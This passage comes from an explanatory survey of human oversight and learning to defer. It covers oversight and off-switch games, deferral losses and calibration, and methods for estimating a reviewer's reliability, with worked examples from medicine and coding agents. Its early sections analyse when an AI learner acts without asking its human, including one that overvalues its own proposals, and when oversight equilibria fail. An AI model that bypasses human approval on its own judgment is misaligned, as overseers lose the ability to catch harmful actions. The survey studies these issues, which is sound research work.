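The proof is that if the switch raises the learner's value, it raises the potential by the same amount. The remainder does not fall, so the human's value does not fall either.

Giving both players the same reward meets both conditions, but then the theorem is true almost by definition. The paper's other example is a game in which overseeing always shuts the system down and each request carries a penalty for the human. It also requires the human to value going ahead at least as highly as the learner does, so it excludes a learner that overvalues its own proposals. Catching such proposals is a main purpose of oversight.

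The guarantee weakens if the rewards differ. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared reward at every step, the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 40. The penalty for stepping into lava in the paper's grid-world experiment is 50, so the guarantee allows a loss almost that large even when the rewards differ only slightly at each step.

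The theorem also covers only one change by one player. In Tong's warehouse, the robot and the operator share a reward too, but the harm still occurs because neither can improve the outcome alone. The robot gains nothing by asking while the operator trusts, and the operator gains nothing by overseeing while the robot plays. The same problem occurs in *The Oversight Game*, where playing and trusting everywhere is a stable outcome however dangerous the proposals are. The paper proves that if any safe pair of policies exists, then one safe pair needs the least oversight. It also proves that neither player can improve on that pair alone while staying safe, but not that training will find it.

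In the experiments, training did find safe behaviour. The grid-world policy had learned a route before the experimenters put lava across it. Both players began by intervening about half the time, so they had many chances to learn that asking and overseeing work together. They ended at about 28%, with no steps into lava. In a second experiment, two language models learned the two roles in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and its overseer oversaw 99.8%. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. But the "human" was a language model, and the simulation made every risky step safe if one model asked and the other oversaw. The experiment is good evidence that two learners can coordinate, but it gives little evidence about whether a person would catch the harm.

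### When a rational human should not decide

In the failures described so far, the human misreads or ignores requests. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that even a perfectly rational human is sometimes the wrong one to decide. They changed the original game so that each side sees only part of the situation. Asking carries no penalty, and both sides want the same outcome.

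In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

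If the assistant always asks, the human can't infer from a request whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Her choices are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, which she blocks when running it is worth 3 and allows when running it is worth −1. The best plan is therefore for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4. If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average payoff would be 2.

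Garber and colleagues proved that a learner can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. If her observations add nothing to the learner's, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the learner defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit will block all code on 1.0 and 1.1, so the assistant should always ask. If she sees the full number, she will allow code on 1.1, which is right for one type of code, B, but wrong for the other, A. Asking about type A then no longer prevents the bad run on 1.1, but still prevents a good run on 1.0. The assistant should therefore run type A without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

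A limited increase in what the assistant can say may also reduce deferral. In one construction, a single extra message takes it from always asking to hardly ever asking. More information can reduce deferral even when the human ignores what a request implies, as Tong's operator does, and in that case it can also lower the payoff.

All these plans are optimal for the payoff in the model, but Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may omit something the human cares about, so acting without her could be unwelcome. They also leave open how often such examples arise in real systems. Still, the deletion example suggests that the learner can easily improve a request by including what it has seen. The user can correctly answer "This code is for version 2.0 only. Run it?"

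### How people read a request

In these models, a request can mean whatever the two sides have agreed it means. Two experiments tested how people respond when told that a model has deferred to them.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when they also saw a message that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but doubt that the specific result would carry over to other tasks.

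It did not carry over to a hospital task. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients who might have any combination of three lung and heart conditions. The model showed a score for some conditions and the message "the model defers to you" for others. Where the model deferred, clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Unnecessary treatments hardly changed.

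Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, although the groups also differed in age and training. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may have contributed too. Before seeing these messages, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. Explaining what a request means evidently does not ensure that people read it that way.

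## Learning a deferral rule from past cases

The value of asking depends on how often the human is right about cases like the current one. A learner can estimate this from past cases if each record contains the input x, the human's answer m and the correct answer y. In a hospital archive, x might be a chest X-ray, m one radiologist's reading and y the consensus of three others. A coding agent's logs rarely contain y, and records that lack m or y need other methods.

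### From Chow's threshold to the optimal rule

When a system predicts the most likely class, its expected loss is one minus that class's probability. If Chow's fixed penalty for declining a case is 0.1, the system should therefore predict only when that probability is at least 0.9.

Once a particular human handles the declined cases, the penalty varies with the input. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the truth is class k, q(x) the probability that the human is right, and c the cost of asking, on a scale where an error costs 1. The expected losses are

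- 1 − p_k(x) for predicting class k;
- 1 − q(x) + c for deferring.

The system should choose the smallest, so it should defer when

q(x) − c > max p_k(x).

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for c = 0 and note that a penalty for asking is easy to add. If the human is equally accurate on every input, the rule reduces to Chow's threshold on the model's confidence.

If the human's accuracy varies across inputs, there may be no such threshold that works. Suppose a system sees two kinds of input equally often. On the first, the model's best class has a probability of 0.55 and the human is right half the time, so the system should keep the case. On the second, the model's best class has a probability of 0.90 and the human is right 97% of the time, so the system should defer if asking costs less than 0.07. A confidence threshold cannot do both, because any threshold that defers the second kind also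 defers the first. The table shows the share of correct answers minus the cost of asking, when that cost is 0.02.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| Defer both | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.715 |
| Defer only where the model is less confident | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 |
| Defer only where the human is better | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.750 |

Deferring the doubtful case, which sounds like common sense, gives the worst result of the four.

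### How a human can beat the best possible model

The 0.97 needs an explanation. If the human sees only x, nothing connects her answer to the truth except x itself. Her chance of being right is then an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often she gives each answer, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So if 0.90 is the best that anyone can do from x, a human who reaches 0.97 must have private information. (Real models fall short of the best possible one, so in practice a human can also win by reading x better.)

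The human's private information makes deferral worthwhile, but it also limits how good a deferral rule can be, because the rule depends only on x. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the X-rays that look like the current one. For half of these patients, the radiologist has an earlier scan on file and is right 98% of the time. For the other half, she has none and is right 55% of the time. Her average is 76.5%, so the best rule based only on the image never defers these cases and is right 80% of the time. A rule that also used whether there was an earlier scan would defer the patients who had one and raise accuracy to 89%.

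More X-rays of the same kind won't close that gap. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that it disappears only if the hidden facts never change which of the two is the better choice for a given x. In this example, an easy fix is to add a field recording whether an earlier scan exists, since the rule does not need the scan itself.

### A loss function with a "defer" output

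Engineers learn the rule by minimising a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the number of errors that the human and the model make together. They don't minimise the error count directly because a small change to a network's weights usually leaves it unchanged, so it can't guide training by small steps.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate needs only one extra output. A network that sorts inputs into K classes gets an additional output labelled "defer", and the usual softmax function turns all K + 1 scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Write s_y for the output of the true class and s_d for the "defer" output. The loss on one past case is

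−log s_y − [1 if m = y, otherwise 0] × log s_d.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the true class has a large output. The second term applies only if the human was right, and is small when "defer" has a large output. If she was wrong, only the first term remains, and raising the true class's output lowers "defer" and every other output. If she was right, the loss includes both terms, but raising either the true class's output or "defer" lowers the other, so the balance over many similar cases determines whether the policy defers.

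With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at

- p_k(x) / (1 + q(x)) for class k;
- q(x) / (1 + q(x)) for "defer".

The system follows the largest output, so it defers when q(x) exceeds every p_k(x), which is the optimal rule when asking the human carries no penalty. On the first input above, the best class gets 0.367 and "defer" gets 0.333, so the system predicts that class. On the second, the best class gets 0.457 and "defer" gets 0.492, so it defers.

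A surrogate has this property, called *consistency*, if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the error count. The earlier loss from Madras and colleagues, in the multiclass form that Mozannar and Sontag gave it, is not consistent. When they trained a system with it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's did not change, so the human never looked like the better choice.

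### Training together or in stages

A simpler approach is to train a classifier as if it were going to work alone, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and defer when the human is more likely to be right than the classifier. With perfect estimates, this staged method also gives the optimal rule. Its weakness is that the classifier uses capacity to fit cases that the human will handle anyway.

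Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the benefit of training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, and the cases fall into two groups. A straight line can separate the classes in the smaller group but not in the larger one, where the human is always right. A classifier trained on all the cases fails to separate the classes in either group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the human and classify the smaller one correctly.

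They also simulated data of this kind 200 times. An inconsistent version of their loss, which ignored the true class wherever the human was right, beat the staged method by 6.4 percentage points on average. The consistent version only matched the staged method, because it was still trained to fit cases that it should have left to the human. The consistency guarantee assumes that the model can be any function, but the models here were linear.

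Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bound the loss from training in stages. They measure a model family's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For any choice of families, some combination of data and human makes staged training worse by at least 1/(d + 1), where d is the classifier family's dimension. For d = 10, that is about 9 percentage points. With the best choice of families, the worst-case loss from staging is at most the deferral family's dimension divided by the classifier family's, so staged training loses little when the classifier family is rich and the deferral family is simple.

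Staged training can even work better than joint training when human answers are scarce. A hospital may have 100,000 X-rays with known diagnoses but only 500 that its new radiologist has read. Standard joint training can use only those 500. Staged training can train the classifier on the rest and use the 500 to learn the deferral rule.

### When the deferral score is not a probability

A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies, so that in cases where the human's score is 70%, the human is right about 70% of the time. An engineer needs calibrated scores to change the penalty for asking the human without retraining, or to tell a doctor how risky a referral is.

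At the optimum, Mozannar and Sontag's "defer" output equals q/(1 + q), where q is the human's chance of being right, so dividing the output by one minus itself gives q. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the softmax allows outputs above one half, which convert to values of q greater than 1. On the second input above, the correct output of 0.492 converts to 0.97. An output of 0.55 would produce the same decision but convert to 1.22, which can't be a probability.

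In a test on CIFAR-10, a simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The converted score exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images. Even with those values capped at 1, the scores differed from the observed frequencies by 7.58 percentage points on average.

Their repair, the *one-vs-all* loss, replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. Each class output estimates whether that class is the truth, and the "defer" output estimates whether the human is right. Because the outputs no longer have to sum to one, the "defer" output estimates q(x) directly. The average miss fell to 3.01 points, and the loss is still consistent. However, the class outputs no longer form a probability distribution.

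A score that is calibrated only on average can still lead the system to defer the wrong cases. In the example with two inputs, the human is right 73.5% of the time overall, so a score of 0.735 for every case is perfectly calibrated on average. With that score, the system wrongly defers the first input (0.735 against the model's 0.55) and wrongly keeps the second (0.735 against the model's 0.90). Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the score has to be calibrated within groups fine enough to separate the cases the human should get from those she shouldn't. They recommend giving the deferral rule the model's confidence as an input, as Madras and colleagues did but most later systems do not. In this example, that would be enough to tell the two inputs apart.

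The requirement becomes harder to meet as the human's expertise becomes more specific. In the extreme case, the deferral rule would contain so much of her knowledge that the system might no longer need her.

### Why even straight-line rules are hard to learn

Engineers with few records often prefer linear models, which need less data. Finding a linear classifier that makes no errors, if one exists, is a routine calculation. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, prove that adding a linear deferral rule makes the problem intractable, assuming that two classes of problems, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists think. Under that assumption, even if some linear classifier and deferral rule together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss.

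The proof uses a human who always answers "no" and a task in which the correct answer is "yes" only where two half-spaces overlap. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight boundary. A perfect system defers every case outside one half-space, where "no" is correct, and uses the other half-space to classify the rest. An algorithm that could find good pairs of deferral rule and classifier could therefore learn overlaps of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard.

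The result concerns the worst case, and Mozannar and colleagues offer two ways to do better on ordinary data. One is an exact search by integer programming, practical for data sets of moderate size. The other is a new surrogate,

−2 log(s_y + [1 if m = y, otherwise 0] × s_d).

When the human was right, the loss now counts the outputs for the true class and for "defer" equally, so the network is not penalised for deferring to her. For linear models and many neural networks, minimising this loss finds an error-free pair if one exists. But the loss is not convex, so training may not reach the minimum, and the hardness result implies that sometimes it cannot.

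In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible pair of classifier and deferral rule had an error rate of 7.5%. Exact search gave an error rate of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best older method 21.4%.

Mozannar and colleagues could not show that their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense, and they left open whether any loss could have both properties. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) reports that losses proposed in 2025 have both, for one-stage and two-stage training and for several experts. The computational obstacle remains, because it applies to any method.

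### A limit on how many cases to defer

A hospital may know how many X-rays its radiologists can read but not what each reading costs. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) therefore cap the share of cases that the system may defer. For any fixed model, the best rule under the cap compares the model's expected loss on each input with the human's. It defers cases where the human's expected loss is lower, starting with the largest differences, and stops if it reaches the cap.

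A cap on deferrals thus works like a penalty for asking. If the human's advantage exceeds 0.05 on exactly a tenth of cases, a 10% cap and a penalty of 0.05 produce the same decisions. The second input from the earlier example, where her advantage is 0.07, would go to her. If the cap were tight enough to push the threshold above 0.07, the system would decide that input itself, despite the higher chance of error. The cap limits only the average share of cases she receives, and this analysis assumes that queues and fatigue do not affect her accuracy.

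The comparison must use the loss from individual human answers, not from their average. Suppose the truth is 5, and half the experts answer 0 and the other half 10. Their average is correct, but the system will defer to a single expert, whose answer will be off by 5.

Okati and colleagues also show that the model that performs best alone is usually not the best one to use when deferrals are capped. Retraining the model without the deferred cases improves the combined result if those cases were still influencing its parameters. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the cases where the human has the greatest advantage over the model and retrains the model on the rest. Finding these cases requires the true answers, which are not available for new cases, so a second model has to learn to predict which cases the algorithm would defer.

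### More than one person to ask

Many systems can choose among several experts, and much recent work concerns this case. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds one "defer" output per expert. The extended loss remains consistent, but *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that it trains badly when the experts overlap.

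If ten experts, each with a 97% chance of being right, replace the one human for the second input, the ideal output for the best class falls from 0.457 to 0.084, and each expert gets 0.091. The order is still correct, but the outputs are smaller because they must sum to one. A case that all ten experts get right also has eleven times as much weight in training as one that they all get wrong. An earlier fix credits only the correct expert with the highest score. This limits the weight, but it lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, and a specialist who starts with a low score may never recover.

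Montreuil and colleagues instead use a softmax for the classes, which compete with each other, and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, because any number of experts can be right at once. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this method beat the obvious extension in all 36 matched comparisons.

A system may also choose what to show the person it asks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the optimal rule to pairs of an expert and a source of information, such as a search result or an extra record. The system picks the pair with the lowest expected error plus fees. The paper cautions against multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. Suppose one expert's expected error plus fees total 0.10 alone and 0.90 with an expensive source, while another's total 0.20 either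 way. The first expert alone is the best choice, but minimizing one version of the multiplied loss selects the second, because that loss still counts the first expert's high total with the source, even though the best choice doesn't use it.

### Results with real human answers

Most tests of these methods use simulated experts, but Mozannar and Sontag used real human labels from CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty crowdworkers' labels to each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. For each image, they picked one of these labels at random as the human's answer, which was right 95.2% of the time. They used half of these images for training and half for testing. Another 50,000 training images had true labels but no human ones, so they trained a model on the first half to predict where a person would err on those 50,000.

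| Method | Accuracy of the pair | Share the classifier kept | Classifier's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Staged comparison of confidence | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

The staged system did no better than the crowdworkers alone. The joint system beat the crowdworkers by about one point while sending them only half the images.

That advantage disappeared when Mozannar and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment in 2023 with a stronger, pretrained classifier. The staged comparison scored 96.8%, the original surrogate 96.0% and their new loss 96.9%. Across nine tasks with real human labels, including hate speech, degraded photographs and chest X-rays, a plain threshold on the model's confidence ranked first among seven methods on four tasks. One would expect this if human accuracy varied little from input to input, or if there were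 too few records to learn how it varied. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the staged comparison first.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests deferral rules on radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with the model's help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chooses between the model and the unaided radiologist, also reached 92.0%. Adding a third option, deferring to a radiologist who sees the model's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. Training with a simple loss to predict who will be right worked better than training with a formal surrogate loss.

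The improvement is large for such a small data set, and 97.5% is the best result from 40 combinations of method and input. The "radiologist" was a pool of up to ten people, because no one person had read enough of the images. A deferral rule that used only the name of the condition did as well as any other, so the gain came from sending all images of a condition to the right reader rather than from identifying difficult images.

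### Prescribing antibiotics

Treatment decisions usually suffer from the selective labels problem, since nobody sees how a patient would have done on another drug. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* by studying urinary tract infections in women. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic at once, and a laboratory reports days later which antibiotics the bacteria resist. The report covers drugs the doctor did not choose, so it shows whether each alternative would have worked.

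The study used 15,806 specimens from two Boston hospitals, training on those from 2007 to 2013 and testing on the 3,941 from 2014 to 2016. The policy chose among four antibiotics and was designed to pick an effective drug while avoiding the two broad-spectrum ones, whose overuse promotes resistance. Doctors had prescribed an ineffective drug in 11.9% of the test cases and a broad-spectrum one in 33.6%. A learned policy that never deferred reduced these rates to 8.9% and 30.4%. Another version, which put more weight on avoiding broad-spectrum drugs, chose an ineffective drug in 10.7% of cases and a broad-spectrum one in 0.9%.

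Boominathan and colleagues then added "defer" as a fifth action, with a reward equal to that of the doctor's actual prescription plus a small bonus. The bonus, the reverse of a penalty for asking, encourages the system to intervene less often, because doctors who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. As the bonus grew, the share of deferred cases rose from 45% to 85%, and the policy kept the cases where doctors did worst. On those cases, its advantage over the doctors grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points in avoiding ineffective drugs and from 20 to 29 points in avoiding broad-spectrum drugs.

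More deferral reduced the benefit over all patients. An advantage of 2.0 points on 55% of cases lowers the overall rate of ineffective prescriptions by 1.1 points, while 3.1 points on 15% of cases lowers it by about 0.5. The average intervention became more useful, but more of the doctors' mistakes were left in place.

These figures also assume that doctors would prescribe as they did before the system existed. Their behavior can change, as it did for the clinicians who missed more treatments after reading "the model defers to you", and a deferral rule learned from the old records would then have the wrong q(x).

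## Judging the human's reliability without an answer key

A deferral rule needs q(x), the human's chance of being right about a case like the current one. The training methods described so far estimate it from records that include the correct answer, but many systems have almost no such records. For instance, a borderline post may get only one moderator's ruling. The engineer must then judge the human from occasional checks, comparisons with other people, or outcomes that depend on the human's choices.

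### Spot checks and planted tests

The obvious method is to draw past cases at random, have a specialist work out the right answers, and count how often the human gave them. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the specialist needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for an operator who approves commands, though. If 1% of commands are harmful, an operator who allows everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the harmful ones. Whether an operator is worth asking depends heavily on her catch rate, the share of harmful commands she blocks. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within 5 points takes 246 harmful commands, and the specialist would have to check about 24,600 commands to find them. At sixty requests a day, the operator would need more than a year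 to review that many.

Checking only the commands she blocked doesn't help much. Suppose she has a catch rate of 60% and a false-block rate of 5%, and sees 10,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful. She blocks 555, and the specialist can soon establish that 60 of those were harmful. But nobody can calculate her catch rate without also knowing how many harmful commands she missed. Those 40 are among the 9,445 she allowed, about one in every 236.

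This is a reason to use planted tests, which don't require a specialist to search for anything. The engineer inserts proposals known to be harmful, makes sure they can't run, and records whether the operator blocks them. If one request in twenty is a test, 4,920 requests include 246 tests. However, the share of harmful requests then rises from 1% to about 6%, which may make the operator check more carefully than she otherwise would. The tests also cover only the kinds of harm the engineer thought of, so an operator who reliably blocks planted deletions may still miss a command that leaks a password.

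A rough estimate of a reviewer's reliability is often enough to decide whether to ask her. In the coding agent example, asking a reviewer with a false-block rate of 3% was worthwhile if her catch rate was above about 21%. If she blocks 12 of 20 planted commands, the 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. That interval is far too wide to measure her performance precisely, but all of it is above 21%, which is enough to justify asking her.

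### What agreement reveals

If several people answer the same questions, their agreement contains information about their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Take three reviewers of a two-way question who make their mistakes independently, and suppose each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so reviewers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability

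p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Now write r = 2p − 1 for each reviewer, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfection. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives exactly r₁r₂. If the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, then

- r₁r₂ = 0.48;
- r₁r₃ = 0.32;
- r₂r₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives r₁² = 0.64, so r₁ is 0.8. Then r₂ is 0.6 and r₃ is 0.4, and the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because reviewers with those accuracies would agree equally often. To rule it out, the engineer has to assume that each reviewer is right more than half the time.

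The standard general method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates separate error rates for each reviewer depending on the correct answer. It starts from a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and calculates each reviewer's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to calculate how probable each answer is in each case, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. With three reviewers and a two-way question, there are seven unknowns: three catch rates, three false-block rates and the share of harmful cases. The eight possible patterns of answers provide seven independent frequencies, which are just enough to solve for the unknowns but leave no data to test whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

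The method fails badly if the reviewers' errors aren't independent. Suppose that in a fifth of cases the description leads all three reviewers to the same wrong answer, as "Remove old run files to free disk space" might. In the other cases they answer independently, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The pairs now agree 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6% of the time, and the same calculation gives the estimates below.

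| Reviewer | Real accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 56% | 78% |

The shared mistakes raised everyone's estimated accuracy while lowering their actual accuracy. Operators who click "allow" on everything are the extreme case, since they agree perfectly with each other. Agreement can expose one careless reviewer among careful ones, but it cannot reveal a misunderstanding that they all share. Spot-checking a few dozen cases where the reviewers were unanimous would reveal a problem as large as the one in the table.

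### Training on the reviewers' own answers

Shared errors do more damage when the system also learns from them. A company that wants to automate part of its hiring may have no record of correct decisions, so the same fallible employees label the training data and later handle the applications the system defers. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) study this arrangement in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*. The simplest way to train such a system is to treat the employees' combined answer as the truth. The system then gives more weight to employees whose answers agreed with the combined one.

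Keswani and colleagues show that a system trained on reviewers' answers can inherit a blind spot that most of the reviewers share. Suppose there are two groups of applicants, and each reviewer is always right about one group but right only half the time about the other. If 80% of the reviewers are unreliable on group A and 20% on group B, a system that starts by picking reviewers at random will be right about 60% of group A and 90% of group B. They prove that further training on these answers does not narrow the gap.

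Their remedy is to start with a guess about who is good at what. A content platform could send a post to moderators who write in its dialect, and an employer could match applicants to employees in the same field. In the example, if the system gives each reviewer a weight of 1 on the group she judges well and 0.1 on the other, it starts with accuracies of about 86% and 99%, which cuts the gap from 30 points to 13. Training then continues as before.

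The system now relies mostly on the guess. If speaking a dialect doesn't make someone a better judge of posts written in it, the system starts with the wrong reviewers and has no correct labels to reveal the mistake. Keswani and colleagues also suggest labelling a small set of posts by hand and scoring each reviewer on posts like those. This spot check is the safer choice where a company can afford it.

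### Facts that the record leaves out

Outcomes can sometimes replace an answer key, but they are known only for the action the human took. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) trains a deferral rule on logs of actions and their outcomes, such as the interest rates offered on microloans and the profits made. The usual way to correct for the missing outcomes is to weight each observed outcome by the inverse of the probability that the human chose that action. If loan officers approved a quarter of the applicants with a certain file, each approved applicant counts four times, once for herself and three times for refused applicants like her.

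Weighting doesn't help if the officers refused everyone with that file, because then there are no repayments to count. Gao and colleagues propose using such consistency where it reflects expertise, because people who always make the same choice may know something. Consistent choices do sometimes reflect knowledge, but they can also come from habit, as when an operator routinely approves every clean-up.

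The weighting also fails if the officers used information that isn't in the file. Suppose they approved the quarter who came across well in an interview that was never recorded. The approved applicants then repay more often than the refused ones would have, but the weighting assigns both groups the same repayment rate. Statisticians call an unrecorded fact that affects both the decision and the outcome a *hidden confounder*.

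Nothing in the log shows how strong the hidden facts are. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, therefore assume a limit on their strength and calculate what could be true within it. The limit concerns odds, meaning the probability that a doctor treats a patient divided by the probability that she doesn't. The assumption is that

1/Λ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden facts) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Λ.

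If Λ = 1, hidden facts don't affect a patient's chance of treatment. If Λ = 3 and doctors treat half of the patients with a certain record, hidden facts can move an individual patient's chance anywhere between 25% and 75%.

Suppose 70% of the treated patients recovered and 40% of the untreated patients did. The 30-point difference might be due to the treatment, or doctors might have treated the patients who looked likely to recover anyway. If we assume a limit on how different the two groups can be, we can calculate a range for the recovery rate under each policy.

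| Λ | Recovery if all were treated | Recovery if none were treated | What the ranges imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | Treat |
| 1.5 | 62.5% to 75% | 33% to 50% | Treat |
| 3 | 47% to 80% | 27% to 60% | Unclear, so defer |

In this example, the ranges start to overlap at Λ = 2. A simple rule is to act when one range lies entirely above the other and defer otherwise. This rule allows for uncertainty in the data but doesn't use the doctor's record, so it would defer to a bad doctor as readily as to a good one.

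Ghoummaid and Shalit improve on it by scoring all three options and training with Mozannar and Sontag's kind of loss. The score, where lower is better, is

- for treating: the highest plausible outcome without treatment minus the lowest with it;
- for not treating: the highest plausible outcome with treatment minus the lowest without it;
- for deferring: the lowest plausible outcome of the action that the doctor did not take, minus the outcome that her patient actually had.

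Lower scores are better. With recovery counted as 1, deferring in the example scores −0.18 on average at Λ = 3 and treating scores 0.13, so the system defers. At Λ = 1.5, treating scores −0.125 and deferring scores −0.07, so the system treats. The paper also offers a version that defers less readily, in which the last score uses the highest plausible outcome instead of the lowest. With that version, deferring at Λ = 3 scores 0.15 and the system treats everyone. The same log and the same Λ can thus lead to opposite decisions, depending on how favorable an assumption the designer makes about the doctor.

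The paper proves that the lowest-scoring option does at least as well as both the doctor and the simple rule, provided that the ranges contain the individual patient's outcome under each action. This offers little assurance for yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, because the ranges describe averages. A patient who recovers has an outcome of 1 and a patient who doesn't has an outcome of 0, and neither number lies between 0.47 and 0.80.

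The experiments are more encouraging. On synthetic data, the method did better than the simulated human at every value of Λ tried, while an earlier method based on weighting did so only near the true value. A second test used real records of premature infants, with simulated outcomes and a simulated expert who was perfect whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was 59% of cases. The learned policy did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, so it seems to have roughly identified the cases the expert handled well.

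Someone has to choose Λ, and Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest that a hospital could adjust it until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, but a Λ chosen this way is no longer a judgement about hidden facts, so the ranges lose their meaning. The method also applies only to the people whose decisions are in the log, and it assumes that they will decide deferred cases as they did before.

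### Buying answers from a better expert

Sometimes the correct answer can be obtained, but not for every case. For example, a senior doctor could re-examine some of a junior doctor's patients, but not all of them. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) studies a learner in this position. The learner can accept the junior's answer, replace it with its own for a small penalty, or request the senior's answer, which counts as correct by definition, for a larger penalty. It finds out the right answer only when it makes that request.

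A learner that always picks the option with the lowest expected loss at that moment may never correct an overestimate of a human's accuracy. Suppose a mistake adds a loss of 1, consulting the senior doctor adds 0.3, and the learner estimates that the junior is right about a certain kind of patient 75% of the time. Accepting the junior's answer has an expected loss of 0.25, so the learner accepts it. If the junior is right only half the time, the true expected loss is 0.5, but the learner never consults the senior about these patients, so its estimate stays at 75%.

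Standard trial-and-error methods don't solve this. They try options that look inferior in order to learn about them, but here the learner gains no information from accepting or replacing. Jarrett and colleagues instead reduce the penalty for asking the senior, by more when the learner should gain more from the answer. To estimate this gain, they compare many versions of the model that all fit the data so far. If every version gives a diagnosis a 50% chance, one more answer will change little. If half the versions give it 95% and half give it 5%, the answer will rule out many of them, so the reduction is large. The penalty returns to normal as the versions converge.

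One experiment used records of 2,000 Alzheimer's patients and a simulated junior whose answers the experimenters scrambled half the time. The greedy rule accepted 305 wrong diagnoses, and the discounted rule accepted 90. The discounted rule did better partly because it asked more often. It also chose better cases to ask about, since a rule that asked equally often but picked cases at random accepted 128 wrong diagnoses.

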